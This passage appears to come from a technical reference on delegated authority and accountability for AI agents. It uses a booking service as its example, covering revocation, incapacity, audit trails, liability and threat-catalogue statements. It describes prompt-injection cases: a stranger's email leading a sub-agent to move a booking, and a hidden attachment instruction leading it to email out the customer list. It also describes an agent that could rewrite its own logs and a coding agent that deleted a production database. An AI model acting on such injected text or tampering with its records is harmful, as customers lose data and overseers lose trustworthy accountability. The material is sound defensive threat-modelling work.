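An agent may hold authority from more than one source. Suppose the accountant's billing agent and the developer's main agent both use an invoice agent, which passes old invoices to an archive agent. The main agent also starts the support sub-agent, which uses a translation agent run by another company. The developer now wants to withdraw one of these grants.

Liu and colleagues define who should lose authority. G is the graph of grants, and reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace a path of grants back to a trusted starting point, here the developer or the accountant. Withdrawing grant *e* should remove authority from:

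T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without", so these are the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it. Two common shortcuts give different answers:

| Withdrawn grant | Who should lose authority | Revoking everything downstream | Revoking only within the developer's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent to invoice agent | Nobody | The invoice and archive agents | The invoice and archive agents |
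| Main agent to support sub-agent | The support and translation agents | The support and translation agents | The support sub-agent only |

Revoking everything downstream interrupts the accountant's work for no reason, but revoking only within the developer's own systems leaves an outside agent with authority that should have ended.

A program that handles each withdrawal correctly on its own can still fail when several grants are withdrawn at once. If the developer and the accountant both withdraw their grants to the invoice agent, it should lose its authority. But a program that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph will find each time that the other path survives, so it will revoke nothing. In tests on 200 random graphs, combining separate results in this way missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The program has to remove all the withdrawn grants before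 it looks for surviving paths.

Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 320 withdrawals where an agent still had another source of authority, their method always preserved the agent's authority and downstream revocation always removed it, as follows from the definition. The more informative finding is that 13 of the 25 combinations contained an agent with more than one source of authority, though the researchers chose the workflows themselves and do not claim that real deployments look the same.

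In the booking service, the accountant's path may allow the invoice agent to read invoices, while the developer's path, now withdrawn, also allowed refunds. The analyst should therefore run the calculation separately for each permission. Otherwise, the refund permission may survive because the accountant's path is still valid, even though that path never included refunds. Zhu and Wang also require a shared agent to switch work in progress explicitly to the surviving grant, since it could otherwise keep using the withdrawn authority while appearing to act under the valid one.

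The definition also assumes that any one path is enough. It would give the wrong answer if deleting a customer required approval from both the developer and the accountant, because losing either approval should then end the permission. The definition determines only who should lose authority, and Liu and colleagues leave open how to notify them.

### When the developer cannot answer

In the cases so far, the developer could withdraw the grant, though sometimes late. A developer who is unconscious in hospital cannot withdraw it, and the agent will keep answering customers under the last instructions it received.

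Bucci and colleagues propose that systems track a person's "subject agency state", meaning how far that person can currently authorise, redirect or revoke what an agent does. They define five levels and draw on legal capacity law, research on interrupted work and the practice of supported decision-making.

| State | Signs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The person is present, coherent and reachable | Nothing; the agent accepts new instructions |
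| Temporarily unavailable | An expected absence with a known end, such as sleep or travel | The agent continues under earlier instructions |
| Impaired | The person responds, but differently from usual | The agent takes only actions approved in advance for this state, and holds new instructions |
| Unresponsive | A sustained break in contact | Authority passes to someone the person chose earlier, who follows wishes recorded in advance |
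| Permanently incapacitated | A formal assessment by a designated evaluator | A legal instrument such as a durable power of attorney takes effect |

A business with one owner particularly needs this. If the developer had named the accountant in advance, someone could decide about refunds during a long illness. Bucci and colleagues also apply the idea to every person in a delegation chain, and to people who become able to hold authority, such as a child who grows old enough to take it over from a parent.

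The draft leaves open who would decide which state a person is in. A formal assessment determines only the last level. If a person is unresponsive, the system would transfer authority without a human decision at the time. Even when a court has already made a guardianship decision, an agent might have no reliable way to learn of it. SpruceID's *Designing Digital Guardianship for Modern Identity Systems* describes these decisions as scattered across probate courts, family courts and government agencies, with no clear mechanism for verifying them digitally.

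The monitoring is also intrusive. Bucci and colleagues want continuous evaluation based on presence, responsiveness, patterns of engagement and behavioural baselines. In the booking service, a program would have to study the developer's Telegram messages for months to notice that the developer seemed confused. It would collect something close to health data, and it could mistake the effects of exhaustion or a new phone for impairment. Bucci and colleagues report that working implementations can derive the signal in real time, but they give no error rates.

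An attacker could also exploit the mechanism by blocking the developer's messages, so that the developer appears unresponsive and control moves to the accountant, whose account might be easier to take over.

If the system misses a real incapacity, it may obey whoever has picked up the developer's phone. If it wrongly classes a healthy developer as impaired, it holds back new instructions while the agent continues with actions already approved. The developer could see false refunds going out and be unable to stop them, because the draft makes no exception for an instruction to stop. The draft requires a record of every change of state but sets out no way for the person affected to contest one.

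A developer could get much of the benefit with less risk by having sensitive grants lapse unless the developer confirms them every week. A named successor could renew them after a waiting period. Zhu and Wang note that regularly renewed credentials limit how long authority lasts after the loss of whoever controls it. This arrangement checks only whether someone responded, so the system doesn't have to judge anyone's state of mind. An instruction that reduces the agent's authority should take effect whatever state the system believes the developer is in.

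### Refusing or continuing when a check fails

Sometimes the bookings service cannot find out whether a grant still holds, perhaps because the authorization server is down. Bucci and colleagues recommend that it refuse by default. They allow exceptions where refusing would do more harm than continuing, as in emergency access, provided someone has designed and justified each one. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci and Lu explicitly apply this default to network outages. They also recognise that refusal has consequences, and that checking at every action adds delay and another component that can fail.

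For refunds and cancellations, refusal is the better choice. A customer can wait an hour for a refund, while money paid to the wrong person may be hard to recover. If the service carried on without the check, an attacker could gain access by overloading the authorization server. If the service refuses instead, the same attack only stops the service, and the developer will notice that. The case for refusal is weaker when the action is harmless. The agent could still send customers a fixed acknowledgement, and the service might accept a check that is five minutes old before showing a customer's own booking.

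Stopping an operation halfway can be worse than refusing it at the start or letting it finish. Suppose the server fails after the agent has cancelled 200 unpaid bookings but before it has told the customers. If the agent is then refused permission to continue, people will turn up for appointments that no longer exist. The developer should treat the cancellations and the notices as one operation, checking the grant before the first cancellation and sending the notices without another check. Bucci and Lu leave each deployment to set its own rules on whether actions already under way may finish.

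When a check fails, the service should ask the developer only if the action is costly and hard to reverse, such as a large refund. Bucci and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests grant broad authority to stop the requests, which would create another standing grant.

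## Tracing actions to responsible parties

Some bad actions will get past these checks, and the developer will then have to find out who was behind them. Suppose the customer with booking 4417 arrives on Thursday 3 December 2026 and learns that the appointment is now a week later, though the customer never asked for a change. The developer does not yet know how this happened. On Monday, a stranger had written to the support address, given the number 4417 and asked for a later date. The support sub-agent passed the request to the main agent, which used the database password to change the date.

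### Four questions about one query

"Who moved the booking?" could mean any of four things.

| Question | Answer for this query | Where the evidence might be |
|---|---|---|
| Which process acted? | The main agent, running `psql` | The database log and the agent's session history |
| Whose authority did it use? | The developer's, through the product's database account | A record of the grant, if anyone made one |
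| Whose content led to the action? | The stranger's email, as reworded by the support sub-agent | The mailbox and the messages between the two agents |
| Who must answer for it? | The developer's business, to the customer; perhaps the stranger, to the business | Contracts and the law, with the logs as evidence |

A business with one human clerk can manage with a single name in the log, because someone can ask the clerk about anything the log omits. The developer can question an agent too, but the answer is newly generated text. *Accountable partial understanding* warns that such an explanation may be plausible without reflecting the process that produced the action.

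The hardest question is which content caused the action. Good records can show which texts were in the model's input, and the provenance graph shows how they got there, but neither shows which text led the agent to act. If an agent changed a date after reading an email, the developer could rerun the session without the email to see whether the agent still changes the date. A single rerun proves little, though, because a model may act differently from one run to the next.

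Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a human principal, within the authority that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions end to end. In this case, the owner of booking 4417 has the most reason to challenge the action but cannot see any of the logs.

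### Two records of the same change

In the default deployment the agent impersonates the product. PostgreSQL doesn't log ordinary statements unless someone turns that on, but if the developer had done so, the log would contain something like this:

```
2026-11-30 14:32:07 UTC [5121] user=booking_app db=production app=psql
LOG:  statement: UPDATE bookings SET date = '2026-12-10' WHERE id = 4417;
```

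An investigator can conclude that someone with the product's password changed the date at 14:32. The program name `psql` suggests that the change didn't come from the website or the payment process, although a program can report any name. The remaining candidates are the main agent and the developer, who use the same workstation and could have run the same command. The record contains nothing that links the change to the email.

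*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that an agent running under a person's local account can impersonate that person. This undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that a party cannot credibly deny an action.

Now suppose that the sub-agent had used delegation, calling the bookings service with its own token. The service could write a record like this:

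```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-30T14:32:07Z",
  "action": "booking:move",
  "target": "booking/4417",
  "new_date": "2026-12-10",
  "subject": "developer",
  "actor": "support-sub-agent",
  "instance": "7f3a",
  "earlier_actors": ["main-agent"],
  "grant": "support-2026-11",
  "task": "request-5093",
  "input": ["email-88213"],
  "reason": "Customer asked for a later date",
  "result": "done"
}
```

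The subject and the actors come from the token's nested actor claim. The investigator can tell that a support sub-agent made the call with authority from the developer while working on request 5093, and that email 88213 was in the sub-agent's input. The investigator opens the email and finds that the sender's address doesn't belong to the owner of the booking.

The fields do not all deserve the same trust, because different parties supply them:

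| Field | Who supplies it | Could a hijacked sub-agent falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| `action`, `target`, `new_date`, `result` | The bookings service | No |
| `subject`, `grant` | The authorization server, in a signed token | No, though the sub-agent could present another valid token that it holds |
| `actor` | The authorization server, from the caller's credential | No, but a thief with that credential would appear under the same name |
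| `instance`, `task`, `input` | The program that runs the sub-agent | Only if that program takes the values from the model |
| `reason` | The model | Yes |

Although the `reason` field is the easiest to read, it is the weakest evidence. In this example it is misleading, because the person who asked was not the customer concerned.

### Denying an action that went through an agent

STRIDE classifies failed attribution as repudiation, and analysts usually picture a customer who cancels a booking and later denies it. When an agent acts for the customer, more people can deny responsibility. If a stranger's email leads the agent to change a booking, the stranger can say that the model misread a harmless question, and the developer can tell the customer that the agent did it. Both claims are hard to refute without a record that connects the email to the change.

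An attacker can try to make a change untraceable. Someone who could change a booking through either the web site, which requires a login, or the support inbox has good reason to choose the inbox if the database log will show only the product's name. The threat model should therefore list "nobody can establish who caused this change" separately from the unauthorised change itself. It should also list false attribution, since an incorrect record can lead the developer to blame the accountant's billing agent for something the support sub-agent did.

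### Where the trail breaks

In the default deployment, several programs and the developer share the product's database account. NIST objects that sharing credentials defeats one of the main purposes of identity management, which is to hold the party behind each transaction accountable. The developer could give each program its own database account in an afternoon. The log would then show which program acted, but still not whose email prompted the action.

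A separate name for each program may not be enough either. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers at the IETF's 127th meeting discussed how loosely OAuth's client identifiers distinguish a program from a single running copy of it. If the main agent starts three support sub-agents, they could all appear as `support-sub-agent`. The record above includes an `instance` field to tell them apart.

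Sub-agents that exist for only a few seconds are also hard to trace. Bucci and colleagues describe sub-agents that call tools, start further delegates and then shut down, taking with them the only evidence of the authority they used. They argue that keeping the agents running longer would not help, because the underlying fault is that nothing links an action to the grant that authorised it. The longer a sub-agent runs without recording its grants, the larger the gap in the record.

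One proposal is for each hop in the delegation chain to attest to what it received and what it passed on, as software suppliers do for the components they ship. In the booking example, the program that launches a sub-agent could record the new instance and its grant before handing over any credential, and the bookings service would record each call as it arrived. These records would survive even if the sub-agent crashed a second later.

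This still leaves what Bucci and colleagues call a shadow delegate, a tool or subprocess that an authorised agent brings into the work without the user's permission. It has no more authority than the agent, so no access check fails, and the audit log contains only the activity of an authorised agent. The main agent can easily introduce a shadow delegate through its shell. If it downloads and runs a script, the script's queries look like the agent's own.

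The shell also allows the main agent to alter its own session history, which is on the same workstation. A common protection is to chain the records with a hash function H:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

Here ‖ means "joined to". Each hash depends on every record before it, so editing Monday's record changes all the hashes after it. But an agent that can write to the whole file can also recompute the whole chain or cut off its end. The developer therefore needs to copy the latest hash regularly to a place where the agent cannot write. With those copies, the chain reveals tampering but does not prevent it. The chain also cannot reveal actions that nobody recorded. The bookings service can prevent such omissions for its own calls by writing the change and the record in one database transaction, so that neither takes effect without the other.

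Even if the agent cannot alter the log, the developer who controls it can, so the log is weak evidence when a customer claims compensation. The service could email a signed receipt to the booking's registered owner after every change, which would give the customer evidence that the developer cannot later edit. A receipt would also have alerted the owner of booking 4417 on Monday afternoon.

### When permission and action are recorded apart

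Even complete logs can fail to connect a grant with its use. The authorization server records that it issued a grant, and the database records that a query ran. If two grants were active when the query ran, an investigator who has to match these records by time cannot tell which grant the query relied on. Bucci and colleagues consider this a structural failure of accountability, because nobody can later show that a specific grant, valid at the time, covered the action.

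This separation let an adversary attach a different request to valid permissions in the deployment mentioned earlier. That system used certificate capabilities, which are signed documents stating what the holder may do, and it signed each request as a separate document.

An invented example from the booking service shows how this can work. The developer has signed permissions P₁, which allow cancellations, for a clean-up job. The support sub-agent's own permissions, P₂, allow it only to move bookings. A hostile email leads the sub-agent to sign the request R₂, "cancel booking 5020". The service would refuse R₂ if it arrived with P₂. So the attacker sends it with P₁, and the service checks:

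Sig(P₁) and Sig(R₂)

Both signatures are genuine, but neither proves that anyone meant the two documents to go together. The operators of the real system fixed the fault by using one signature for both:

Sig(P ‖ R)

Replacing either document now changes the signed text, so the check fails. To pass it with a new pair, the attacker would need the signer's key or a signer willing to approve that pair. The repair also helps an investigator, because anyone entitled to verify one document must also have the other. The repair does not stop an attacker from sending the same signed pair twice, so each pair also needs a unique number that the service accepts only once.

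An agent and a person submitted an IETF draft without the working group's authorisation, but the submission involved no forgery or substitution. An automated Slack notification, rather than the group's own review, revealed it. According to Bucci and colleagues, one record showed a valid contributor and another showed an unauthorised submission, and nothing linked the two.

The contributor's access shows whose authority the agent used on GitHub, but not whether the working group had separately agreed to the submission. The harm was probably small, since a draft doesn't commit the group to anything. A business could lose more if it can't tell whether the right person approved an action. If the accountant has to approve refunds above 500 and the approval exists only in a chat message, the payment log will show a valid account whether or not the accountant agreed. Storing the approval's identifier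 with the refund would link the two.

### What NIST asks for and what the Foundation adds

NIST says organisations should treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. According to the August post, existing standards, including OAuth 2.0, already supply much of what this needs, but consumer services are harder because a company has little control over a visiting agent's identity and may be unable to distinguish it from a human who has shared a password. The post announced a sequel on principles for durable design, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October.

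A project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began with a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which invited public comments between February and April. Under "Auditing and non-repudiation", the paper asks how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, how to ensure non-repudiation, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation.

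Three of the project's proposed areas of work closely match the first three attribution questions: linking an agent's actions to its identity, linking the agent to a specific user, and tracking where its prompts and input data came from. The draft mentions accountability as a reason for linking agents to users but does not address how to decide who must answer for an action. It also puts company deployments first and leaves individual agents for possible later work, so the project's first phase is unlikely to give the developer of the booking service a ready-made design.

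In the Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft, which starts from the fourth question, Bucci and colleagues write that an agent "cannot be sanctioned for misdeeds". A record therefore has to identify the person or institution behind the agent, because only they can pay compensation or lose a licence. *Accountable partial understanding* similarly compares agents with human staff. A colleague who approves a change can be questioned and has professional and legal duties, whereas an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility.

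These positions are compatible, but the Foundation's is more demanding. NIST would accept an agent identity bound to "the user or system" that operates it, but neither a system nor an agent can be sanctioned. If the billing agent's record ends at "payment process", someone still has to record which person or company is responsible for that process. The Foundation also wants the record to show that the authorisation was still valid when the agent used it, which an identity alone cannot establish.

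When no one has assigned responsibility, Bucci and colleagues suggest using a default from human organisations, where people answer for their delegates unless they can meaningfully assign responsibility to someone else. This is simple for the booking service, because the developer is both user and operator. It is harder when the translation agent belongs to another company. Bucci and colleagues warn that untracked liability can fall on a neutral operator merely because nobody else can be found. The developer should therefore name a responsible party for each outside agent before using it.

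### What a signature does not prove about intent

In the mistaken cancellation of paid bookings, valid signatures on every token and query would prove that the developer's agent ran the command under the developer's grant. They would not prove that the developer wanted the bookings cancelled, though someone reading the record might think so.

The developer's original instruction is the missing evidence. If the log keeps its exact wording beside the command, a reader can see that the word "unpaid" was lost between the two. Logging the instruction is also the most practical response to the NCCoE's question about logging intent, because the developer wrote it, whereas an agent's report of its own intent is more model output. Bucci and colleagues point out that current frameworks provide a way to attest that someone gave consent but no standard way to attest why.

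A developer asked to approve each command may click "allow" out of habit, which NIST warns undermines the accountability that approval was meant to provide. A signed approval proves that someone with access to the developer's account approved the request. It is better evidence of intent if the request displayed "this will cancel 212 bookings, 140 of them paid" rather than a line of SQL, so the log should also keep what the developer saw.

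The meaning of a record can change between organisations too. An outside booking partner might treat "cancel" as including a refund, while the developer's service treats refunds separately. The record would reach the partner intact, but anyone who read it by the partner's rules would misunderstand it. Bucci and colleagues recommend that such records refer explicitly to the vocabulary and policies of the place where each action happened.

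### Who is legally liable

A delegation chain does not by itself determine who is liable in court. In US law an agent is a person who agrees to act for another, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) concludes that a computer program cannot be one. It treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. On that view, the developer is in much the same legal position over the change to booking 4417 as if a faulty script had made it.

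A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the facts are close to those of a support agent that writes to customers.

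Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, address the risk that, where liability depends on intent, people might escape it by using software that has no intentions. They would instead hold the people and organisations that design, deploy and use the software to objective standards, such as reasonable care. A court applying that standard to the booking service would ask whether the developer had left sandboxing off or ignored earlier complaints. A signature on the query would not show either, so the developer should also keep a record of how the agent was configured and who reviewed it.

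Kolt (2025) is more doubtful about the usual remedies, arguing in *Governing AI Agents* that the incentives, monitoring and enforcement principals use to control human agents may work badly on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. This supports the Foundation's point about sanctions. It also weakens the case for relying on logs to catch errors, because an agent can produce far more records than a solo developer can review.

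Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault. Logs are most useful for the second argument, since they may show whether an outsider, a plugin's author or the developer's own settings contributed to the loss. How a court would divide the loss among the parties is unsettled and will depend on the country and the contracts involved.

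### How much to record about people

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but worries about what identification would reveal about their users. Web tracking can show that someone visited several airline sites, while an agent's instructions could also show that the person has a medical condition, a limited budget and a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. If every service received the full delegation chain with stable identifiers, companies could combine their records and follow one person across all the services.

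A customer of the booking service might explain in an email that an appointment has to move because of chemotherapy. If the log copied the email into every record, that fact would spread to the database, the backups and anyone who investigates an unrelated fault. The example record therefore contains only a reference, `email-88213`. The text stays in the mailbox, where the developer can restrict access and delete it after a fixed period. That period should be at least as long as customers have to raise a dispute, because nobody can check whose content led to the change once the email is deleted.

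Outside services need much less information about who is responsible. As Flanagan points out, an agent can prove that it has authority for an action without naming the person who granted it. A payment company could receive a token that permits one refund on one invoice and carries an identifier that the developer's server uses only for that company. In a dispute, the server could reveal whom the identifier represents. The payment company could not match the identifier with another company's records, although other details, such as an email address, might still allow a match.

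This arrangement concentrates the sensitive information in the authorization server, so an attacker who broke into it could link all the separated records again. The payment company must also trust the developer to cooperate in a dispute. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for refunds of ordinary size. For a very large payment, the company may insist on a name before it acts, and the developer would have a weak case for refusing.

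## Choosing a threat catalogue and writing threat statements

The analysis so far has followed the booking service's own grants, emails and logs, so it can miss problems that nobody thought to look for. A threat catalogue helps to find them by listing published ways that one kind of system tends to fail. The analyst checks the deployment against each entry and writes a threat statement for each one that applies.

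Several catalogues of threats to agents appeared in 2025, including two from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), which publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17, with scenarios and countermeasures. OWASP developed its shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2025) over more than a year with over 100 contributors.

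*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO, which lists threats for each of seven layers: the model, data operations, agent frameworks, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of users and other agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) presents ATFAA, which has nine threats in five groups and matches each threat to a STRIDE category. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, "A" for attacks specific to AI agents, and automates the analysis.

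### What the catalogues contain on delegation

None of the five has a category for delegation itself, so the analyst has to collect entries from several places. The most directly relevant ones concern inherited authority. OWASP's T3, privilege compromise, covers attackers who exploit badly configured permissions or roles that an agent inherits. The closest entry in the Top 10 is ASI03, identity and privilege abuse.

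*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of the Top 10, illustrates ASI03 with a coding assistant that has a powerful GitHub token. The token leaks to a less privileged agent when the assistant hands over a task. An attacker then sends that agent a request, and the agent uses the token to make a private repository public or delete it. The main agent in the booking service could cause the same failure by copying the settings file into its instructions to the support sub-agent.

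OWASP's guide also covers confused deputies, and recommends checking whether the user who submitted the prompt is allowed to perform the requested action. Taken literally, that check would pass in the booking service, because the user is the developer, who is allowed to do anything. The hostile text, however, comes from a customer's email. The analyst should therefore apply the check to everyone in the influence graph.

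Other entries deal with requests that pass between agents. Under T14, OWASP describes an attacker who sends a request back and forth between agents until one assumes that another has already checked it and grants it. The booking service is vulnerable to this attack if the main agent assumes that the sub-agent verified the customer.

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) identifies "unsafe delegation escalation" as a gap in an earlier OWASP guide to multi-agent systems. In its example, an agent that should only verify other agents' work inherits the power to carry out tasks. If the developer added an agent to check outgoing replies, and the main agent passed on its own settings when starting it, the checker would also have shell access.

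OWASP's December 2025 documents cover inherited permissions, so that gap has since narrowed. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt rated another threat, goal drift, as only partly covered. In goal drift, a task changes a little each time one agent passes it to the next, without any malicious input.

The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a ten-phase playbook, is more helpful on delegation than Huang's original list. The analyst maps how user and agent identities pass through the system and finds where they get lost. In the default booking service, they get lost where the main agent logs in as the product. The playbook uses an older OWASP list that ends at T15, so the analyst has to add T16 (abuse of agent communication protocols) and T17 (supply chain compromise).

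ATFAA has the most specific entry on attribution. It describes how an attacker can spread an attack over several agents or use short-lived identities so that no record connects the parts. Huang's entry on repudiation covers agents that deny their own actions, which matters less here than customers, outsiders or developers who blame an agent.

Failures without an attacker are the hardest to classify. OWASP's guide lists the deletion of a production database by a coding agent at the software company Replit under supply chain attacks, while Sotiropoulos's slides list it under rogue agents. OWASP's T7 might fit better, since it includes agents that misinterpret their goals without malicious input. Analysts should therefore treat an incident's catalogue entry as a label that is only weak evidence of its cause.

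The catalogues also use the same labels for different threats. T3 is privilege compromise in OWASP's guide and memory poisoning in ATFAA, while T1 is memory poisoning in OWASP's guide and the confused deputy in *Delegation Without Trust*. A threat list should therefore give the catalogue's name with each number.

| Catalogue | Question about delegation to take from it | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
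| OWASP's guide | Which permissions does each agent inherit, and which agents trust each other's checks? | A first pass through one deployment |
| OWASP's Top 10 | Could a stored credential or inherited role reach the wrong agent? | A short review, or a talk with non-specialists |
| Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt | Does the task or the authority change as agents pass it on? | Chains of several agents |
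| MAESTRO | Where does the original user's identity get lost? | Large systems that several teams run |
| ATFAA | Can permitted actions combine into a forbidden one? | Teams that already use STRIDE |
| ASTRIDE | None specific to delegation | A rough first draft from a diagram |

OWASP's guide suits the booking service best. It sorts threats by six questions: whether the agent plans its own steps, relies on memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, needs human involvement and works with other agents. All six answers are yes for this service, so the developer has to consider all 17 threats. Without the support sub-agent, the last answer would be no and three threats would no longer apply.

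The evidence behind these lists is mostly expert opinion. Seven researchers and practitioners reviewed ATFAA, and Narajala and Narayan describe it as primarily theoretical. They also rate each threat, but two ratings ("Very High" likelihood and "Severe" detection difficulty) are not on their own scales, so the developer should not use them to rank threats.

### How far to trust ASTRIDE's automated analysis

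In ASTRIDE, several models that can read images each predict threats from a diagram of the system, and another model combines their predictions into one list. To train and test the image models, Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 automatically generated records, each containing a diagram with labelled threats. They set aside about 200 of these for testing.

Bandara and colleagues report the loss for the image models as one kind of result. Loss measures how far a model's output is from the expected answer. It was up to about three times higher on diagrams outside the training set than on the training set. They acknowledge signs of overfitting, meaning that the model had partly learned the peculiarities of its training examples.

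The other is a comparison of outputs before and after training. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram. Afterwards it also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use, and suggested more detailed countermeasures.

The examples in the ASTRIDE evaluation show that training made the models produce longer and more specific lists of threats in the intended format. The evaluation doesn't support Bandara and colleagues' conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification", because it doesn't count correct, missed or false threats or compare the models with human analysts. A model trained to list every known threat for every component would also have found more threats than it did before training.

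A developer could use such a list to prompt further thought about the booking service. But it would be a poor guide to delegation, because the diagrams show components and data flows but don't necessarily show who lent the database password to whom.

### From a vague note to a threat statement

Suppose the developer's first note reads, "A hacker could use prompt injection to get into the database." Nobody could tell from it what to fix, or how to test the fix. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* recommends a fixed sentence, which it calls a threat grammar. In shortened form:

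A [source] with [prerequisites] can [action], which leads to [impact], negatively impacting [assets].

| Field | What belongs in it | Vague note | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The actor or origin of the threat | A hacker | An outsider |
| Prerequisites | Conditions that must be true for the threat to work | None | The outsider knows the support address, and the main agent answers every request from the sub-agent |
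| Action | What the source can do | Use prompt injection | Hide an instruction in an attachment that makes the sub-agent request the customer list and email it out |
| Impact | The direct consequence | Get into the database | Every customer's contact details reach the outsider |
| Assets | The specific things affected | The database | The customer records |

The repaired statement reads:

> An outsider who knows the support address, in a deployment where the main agent answers every request from the support sub-agent, can hide an instruction in an attachment that makes the sub-agent request the customer list and email it out, which leads to the disclosure of every customer's contact details, negatively impacting the customer records.

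"Hacker" suggests someone with the skill to break in, whereas this outsider needs only an email account. The prerequisites matter most, because blocking any one of them would stop the threat. The developer can't keep the support address secret but can limit which requests the main agent answers.

The new action describes particular tool calls, so a tester can send such an attachment and watch for them. The new impact corrects a mistake, since the outsider never gets into the database. It also separates disclosure from deletion, because deletion would need its own statement and probably a different control. Naming the customer records reminds the developer that the reporting dashboard may hold a copy.

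The wording can vary as long as every field is present. AWS's examples use "resulting in" for "which leads to". They also end with a property, such as the confidentiality of the data in a database, where the grammar specifies an asset. A statement records what can go wrong, and AWS keeps the steps by which it could happen in a separate, optional list.

### Statements as data

In June 2026 AWS (2026) added threat modelling to its Security Agent, as a public preview. The tool reads design documents or source code and produces threats under the six STRIDE categories. (Another tool, ThreatForest, also generates statements automatically.) People can add their own threats too, and AWS's *CreateThreat* documents the interface for doing so, in which each part of the grammar has its own field. The repaired statement would look like this:

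```json
{
  "agentSpaceId": "booking-service",
  "threatJobId": "review-2026-12",
  "threatSource": "Outsider",
  "prerequisites": "Knows the support address; main agent answers every request from the sub-agent",
  "threatAction": "Hide an instruction in an attachment that makes the sub-agent request the customer list and email it out",
  "threatImpact": "Disclosure of every customer's contact details",
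  "impactedAssets": ["customer records"],
  "impactedGoal": ["Confidentiality", "Authorization"],
  "stride": ["INFORMATION_DISCLOSURE", "ELEVATION_OF_PRIVILEGE"]
}
```

The `impactedGoal` field separates an asset from its confidentiality, which AWS's earlier examples mixed up. Other fields hold the full sentence, a severity, a recommendation, the source files that support the threat, and an "anchor" that ties the threat to one element of the data flow diagram. AWS also records whether a customer or AWS's agent created the threat entry, and whether the threat is open, resolved or dismissed.

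With the statements in this form, a short script could list every open threat to the customer records, or flag a threat for review when one of its supporting files changes. The developer would also need it to find incomplete statements, because the interface requires only the two identifiers at the top and would accept a threat with no source, action or impact.

The prerequisites are a single piece of text, so a script can't easily check them one at a time. A tool that works from code and documents can't find a grant that exists only in a Telegram message, such as "handle support", so the developer has to add threats from such grants by hand.

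### Three more fields for delegated authority

The repaired statement still leaves out the earlier analysis's findings that the sub-agent has no database access of its own and that the main agent used the developer's access. A reader might therefore try to fix the problem by removing permissions from the sub-agent, which would change nothing. Neither the grammar nor the interface has a place for this information, and a single anchor can't represent a fault that arises between two agents.

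The three fields below are this reference's own proposal. They are not part of the AWS grammar, and nobody has tested whether they help analysts.

| Added field | What it records | In the customer-list threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authority used | Each grant that lets the action succeed, and who lent it | The product's database account and the mailbox, both lent by the developer |
| Hop | The step in the delegation chain where something should have narrowed, checked or ended the authority | The sub-agent's request to the main agent |
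| Steered by | Everyone whose content could influence the action | The outsider, through the attachment |

The values for "authority used" come from the authority graph. *Accountable partial understanding* notes that attackers can exploit an agent's authority without compromising the agent, such as by getting a person to approve an action that looks urgent. It suggests asking afterwards whether the authority was accountable in its scope, evidence and assumptions, which is hard to answer if the threat list does not name the authority.

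The hop comes from the delegation chain and identifies where the developer should put the repair. It also fits the requirement in *Delegation Without Trust* that the authority at every hop be cryptographically traceable to a human grant.

The "steered by" field comes from the influence graph. *Conflux* (2026) defines privilege escalation as an action that some principal influenced without being authorised for it, so nobody has to judge whether a text is a prompt injection. The same document may be safe if only the developer can write to it and unsafe if a customer can. A script could compare the names in this field with the people authorised for the action and flag any mismatch as a possible confused deputy. The main result in *Conflux* does not cover delegation, so the paper supports this field but not the other two.

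The developer could put these values in the AWS interface's free-text comment field. A separate file that lists them by threat identifier would be easier for a script to read.

### Four statements for the booking service

Statements 1, 3 and 4 describe the default deployment with the support sub-agent added. Statement 2 describes the later design, in which the sub-agent has its own tokens.

1. A malicious customer who knows someone else's booking number, in a deployment where the main agent does not check who owns a booking, can email a request for a new date, which leads to a change that the owner never wanted, negatively impacting the bookings table and the owner.
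2. A customer whose refund ticket has closed, in a deployment where the authorization server keeps renewing the sub-agent's refund token, can report the same fault again, which leads to a second refund, negatively impacting the business's money and its invoices.
3. A customer or outsider who wants to avoid blame, in a deployment where several programs share one database account, can get the agents to change a booking by email, which leads to a dispute that nobody can settle, negatively impacting the audit log and whoever bears the loss.
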